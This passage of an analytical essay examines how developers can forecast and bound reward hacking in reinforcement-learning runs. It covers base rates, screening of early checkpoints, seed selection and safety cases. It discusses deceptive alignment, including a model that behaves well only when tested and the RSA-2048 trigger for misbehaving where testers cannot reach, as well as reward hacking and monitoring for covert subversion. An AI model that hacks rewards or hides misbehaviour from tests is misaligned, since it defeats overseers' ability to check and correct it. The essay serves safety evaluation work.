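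Other work studies activations within a single answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) detects hacking while a model is still writing, using detectors trained using a model fine-tuned on examples of hacking. *Breaking Bad* (2026) needs no such examples. It identifies an internal state that is associated with a task going badly and precedes a hack, and tests that state's effect by strengthening or weakening it. Both methods could help measure the hacking rate at a checkpoint, but neither predicts how further training will change that rate.

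### What an onset forecast leaves open

SimHack forecasts a distribution of onset times for a training recipe, so two runs of the same recipe get the same forecast even if one will start hacking at step 60 and the other at step 200. The simulator could in principle start from a partly trained model's behaviour, which would make the forecast specific to that run, but Deng and colleagues tested it only from the beginning of reinforcement learning.

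The forecasts also apply only to loopholes that appear in the reference runs. In the published tests, the new recipes used problems from the same pool as the reference runs and left the same loophole open. The simulator has three categories of behaviour, so it can't predict that a model will discover a loophole nobody has labelled.

Forecasting when hacking will start doesn't identify the motive a model acquires. One model might learn a narrow habit of tampering with code tests, while another learns to do whatever scores well in any task. Both would produce outputs labeled "hack", and both could start hacking at the same step. Beigi and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher warning scores also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding (R² = 0.77). This suggests that something broader than a coding habit was developing, but both measures rose during training, so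 the correlation alone can't show that one caused the other.

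## What a forecast can support in a safety claim about one model

SimHack gives the same forecast for every run of a recipe, but a developer about to release a model has to defend the safety of that particular model. The defence may be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for its context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a developer may have to argue for safety before there is a finished model to test.

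Suppose the worry is one bad proxy, such as tampering with tests. The developer could claim that

- this recipe rarely produces the bad proxy;
- this run is unlikely to end with it;
- this finished model does not have it.

To support a claim about the recipe, the developer needs many finished runs, all labelled with conflict tests. For a claim about one run, they need a reading from that run and a record of how well such readings predicted the results of earlier runs. For a claim about the finished model, they need tests of that model, and its training history is useful mainly because it suggests what to test for.

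A training recipe's failure rate doesn't establish whether one model is good, because a recipe that fails once in 1,000 runs may have failed this time, and one that fails often may have succeeded. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold if the model were retrained with a different seed.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a developer trains *n* runs of a recipe and none of them ends with the bad proxy. If the true base rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the base rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

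(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

A hundred clean runs therefore rule out base rates above about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out anything above 0.1%.

A small batch of runs will probably miss a rare outcome. In the maze study, one agent in 512 had a strong preference that none of the others shared. A batch of 20 runs would miss an outcome of that frequency (511/512)²⁰ ≈ 96% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a developer would need about 1,530 runs, or roughly 1,000 GPU hours in the simplified maze and 61,000 in the original one. A single sighting also leaves the rate very uncertain. One case in 512 runs gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

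The 3/*n* bound assumes that the conflict test detects every bad run. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the recipe the developer's claim covers. If 100 fine-tuning runs all start from one pretrained model and the test finds no bad runs, that is evidence about fine-tuning that model, but only weak evidence about fine-tuning another.

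### The developer who trains one large model

For a developer who trains a single large model, *n* is 1. Setting 1 − *p* to 0.05 gives an upper bound of 95%, so one clean run rules out only values of *p* above 95%.

Repeating only the last part of training takes less compute than repeating all of it, but a developer who does so has usually changed something about the training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a news report that OpenAI dropped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. If it changes the training to avoid the same failure, the next run will be the first run of a new recipe.

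Smaller runs are the obvious substitute. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 and meanwhile ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

Smaller runs can expose a loophole that nobody had listed, and a larger model may well find the same one. They can also help a developer choose between training recipes. SimHack used runs of a smaller model to rank recipes for a larger one, although the problems and the loophole were the same for both. Researchers can also deliberately train small models to follow the bad proxy and check whether the planned tests detect it.

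However, smaller runs can't supply the large model's base rate unless there is reason to think the rate carries over. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of outcomes at one model size but only one in a model three times as large. Some failures may also require abilities that small models lack, such as recognising when they are being tested.

An invented example shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose 300 clean small runs put the small-scale rate at 1% or less. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that this carries over to the large model, and that if it doesn't, the large model's rate could be 30%. The overall risk is then up to

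0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%.

Training 3,000 small runs instead of 300 would lower the risk only to about 6.1%, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about whether the results of small runs hold at larger scale. A few runs of intermediate size would probably be a better use of the compute.

The developer can also fork the large run itself. From a checkpoint 90% of the way through training, 20 continuations take as much compute as two full runs. If all 20 end without the bad proxy, the chance that this run would end with it is below about 14%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to this run from that checkpoint onwards, and it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how often the recipe produces the bad proxy.

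### From an early reading to a probability

A cheaper way to support a claim about one run is to test an early checkpoint. Suppose that 5% of runs of a recipe end with the bad proxy. The test flags 90% of the runs that will end badly (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the runs that won't (its specificity). In 1,000 runs, one would expect:

| | Ends with the bad proxy | Ends without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
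| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged runs, 45 (32%) end badly, compared with 5 (about 0.6%) of the 860 cleared runs. Although the test is right 90% of the time, about two-thirds of flagged runs would have turned out fine. A flag is a good reason to examine a run more closely, but a developer who abandoned every flagged run would mostly be discarding good ones.

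The figure of 0.6% looks strong enough for a safety case, but it depends on the base rate as well as the test. A flag from this test multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 9, and a clear result divides them by 9. The same test gives very different answers for different recipes:

| Base rate | Chance of a bad outcome if flagged | If cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 512 | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
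| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

A developer with one large run doesn't know which row applies. The test still helps because it reduces the odds ninefold in every row, but a developer who states a probability for this run in a safety case also has to justify a base rate.

The safety claim also needs evidence that the test is accurate, and measuring sensitivity requires runs that ended badly. At a base rate of 5%, collecting 20 of these means training about 400 runs. If the test had flagged 18 of the 20, the estimated sensitivity would be 90%, but the true value could be from about 68% to 99%. At 68%, a cleared run would end badly about 1.8% of the time, three times as often as in the example. Researchers also have to score the test against the proxy each network uses at the end of training, since a network can switch proxies after the test.

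### Path dependence and the two kinds of consistency

Hebbar and Hubinger argue that high path dependence makes checks in the middle of training more useful. If a model's properties persist once they form, a developer can examine the model while it is still fairly simple and expect the result to hold for the finished model. With low path dependence, late changes can remove the structures that the developer checked, so the early result may no longer apply.

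Their argument leads to the opposite conclusion when applied across laboratories. If small details of training change how a model generalises, a laboratory that copies another's recipe imperfectly may get a different proxy. Laboratories would have to match each other's procedures very closely, especially if alignment is more sensitive to the details than capabilities are. If both are equally sensitive, a bad copy would also produce a less capable model, and the laboratory would notice. With low path dependence, small differences in procedure matter less, so one laboratory's finished models are a better guide to another's.

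Claims about individual runs are therefore more suitable when path dependence is high, and claims about recipes when it is low. The difference matters a lot when many developers use the same recipe. Suppose that 20 laboratories each train one model with a recipe that produces the bad proxy in 5% of runs. The chance that at least one of them gets the bad proxy is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so each laboratory would need to check its own run even though it could truthfully call the outcome unlikely.

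This trade-off does not always hold. In the grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues, runs can end differently and early readings can also be unreliable, so neither a few finished runs nor a single early reading is a good guide to how the next run will end. Both kinds of evidence work in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model with a reliable shortcut, where the shortcut dominates from early in training and is still dominant at the end on almost every seed. A developer therefore has to measure separately how much runs vary and how well early readings persist.

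### Choosing the best seed

A developer might train several models and release the one that does best on a safety test. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, examined whether such a choice is reliable. They trained 10 small image classifiers, with different seeds, on each of two datasets. One was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the other was a set of pictures of the surface of Mars, some showing frost.

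They then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image would alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of 100 test images for which the verifier finds such a proof. The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.057 percentage points, but at one size of permitted change their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

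Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared each network's results on them, to test whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6% at every size of change they tested. On the Mars images it ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%, so the best seed on one half was often not the best on the other.

Some of this difference may come from how much the seeds really differed. Where the correlation was lowest, the Mars networks' scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and the choice of 100 images could by itself produce one of nearly 5 points. The MNIST scores varied far more than that. The correlation of 31.1% is also very uncertain because it comes from only 10 seeds, and the true value could be close to 80% or below zero. The results therefore support a warning about seed selection better than a precise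 estimate of how often it fails.

Le and Cao consider the reply that a proof applies to a particular network, regardless of how the developer chose it. They object that picking a seed after seeing the results amounts to tuning a hyperparameter on the test set. The proofs remain valid for the 100 images, but the selected network's score is a biased estimate of how it would do on other images.

The same bias affects conflict tests. If 10 networks each follow the intended rule on exactly half of all possible questions, the top scorer on a 100-question test will get about 58% on average, but only about 50% on new questions. A developer who selects a run this way should therefore report its score on questions not used for the selection.

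### Good behaviour as a strategy

New test questions don't solve the problem if a model behaves well because it is being tested. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes a model that has an unintended goal and performs well in training so that training won't change that goal. He borrows Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who has inherited a company and must hire someone to run it. A schemer who wants the company for himself can interview just as well as a candidate who wants to help. Hubinger says a deceptively aligned model likewise behaves during training exactly as a well-aligned one would.

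This changes the screening calculation. Suppose that half of the 50 bad runs in the example produce models that pass every test, and that the test still catches 90% of the others. About 27 of the 882 cleared runs would then be bad, or 3.1% instead of 0.6%. Even a test that caught all of the other bad runs would lower this only to 2.8%. A developer can't measure the problem by counting past failures, because these finished models would pass the conflict tests that supply the labels.

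One commenter asked why developers couldn't test the model on inputs unlike its training data, where training has had no chance to shape its behaviour. Hubinger answered that the model might misbehave only on inputs that the developers can't produce. His example, which comes from Paul Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. A model could wait to misbehave until it saw the factors, which it could check by multiplying them. Testers couldn't trigger this behaviour because they couldn't supply the factors. The example shows that passing every available test can't prove a model safe, but not that training tends to produce such models.

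Robert Kirk disputed that second point. Hubinger had said that turning a proxy into a long-term goal would be a small change for training to make. Kirk replied that the model would first need the ability to plan over long periods, and that some proxies make sense only within a single task. He also questioned whether deception is the simpler solution. To do well in training, a deceptive model needs an internal representation of what training rewards. An honest model could adopt as its goal whatever that representation refers to, which might be no more complicated. Kirk still thought deceptive alignment was very possible.

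Alex Turner objected to Hubinger's use of the colour-and-shape example to show that training finds the simplest rule. He argued that image classifiers often rely on texture because developers train them on small random crops, which preserve an object's texture but not its shape. He said that training on larger crops reliably leads classifiers to use shape instead. Hubinger replied that the data and the network's biases both matter. If Turner is right about the crops, a developer can change the base rate by changing the data, but that doesn't help detect deception in a finished model.

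No one knows what share of bad runs would be deceptive, and informed guesses differ widely. Hubinger put the chance of an existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment at about 60%, though he asked readers not to take his numbers too seriously. Christiano called that estimate quite implausible and put the total risk from misalignment this century at perhaps 20%.

Evidence from current models is mixed on how well tests predict behavior in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaved well only when tested would be expected to show the opposite pattern. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But tests can miss failures even when a model is not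 being deceptive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

One advantage of testing an early checkpoint is that a less capable model is less likely to recognise a test, but the test can't reveal a goal that forms later.

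### What OpenAI's guidelines cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

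Most of the proposed evidence concerns the recipe or the run:

| Proposed evidence or safeguard | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Reviewing datasets, adjusting graders to penalise hacks, analysing earlier runs | The recipe |
| Tracking whether the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block progress; monitoring its actions live | The run |
| Alignment tests and worst-case stress tests | The checkpoint tested, or the finished model if repeated at the end |
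| Isolating the model from outside systems and attacking that isolation with checkpoints from training | How much harm a misaligned model could do |

Reviewing the graders removes known reasons for a model to learn reward hacking, which should lower the base rate but doesn't measure that rate. The analysis of earlier runs comes closer to measuring it, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how similar those runs were to the new one, and frontier developers often change their training recipes.

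Unlike a forecast, the safeguards in the last row are meant to limit harm even if the model has adopted a bad proxy. OpenAI relies on them most heavily during training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), alignment is less certain at that stage, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves on to internal use or release.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under the guidelines, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading answers. Such a record could also help developers check whether runs are independent. If one misaligned model had graded answers in several later runs, those runs could all acquire the same proxy, and counting them as separate observations would overstate the evidence for the base rate.

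thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. For forecasting, this would be a clear improvement, because a blocked attempt is as informative about the model's proxy as a successful one.

An outside assessment may separate the claims more clearly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an agreement under which six people from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion (covert action against the developer's intentions): that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning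 behind it.

The claim about training concerns the recipe, while the claims about tests and internal use concern particular models. The claim about detection corresponds to the sensitivity of the early test in the screening example. If monitoring catches only half of all attempts, and detects each one independently, a model that makes three attempts during internal use still has a one-in-eight chance of a clean record.
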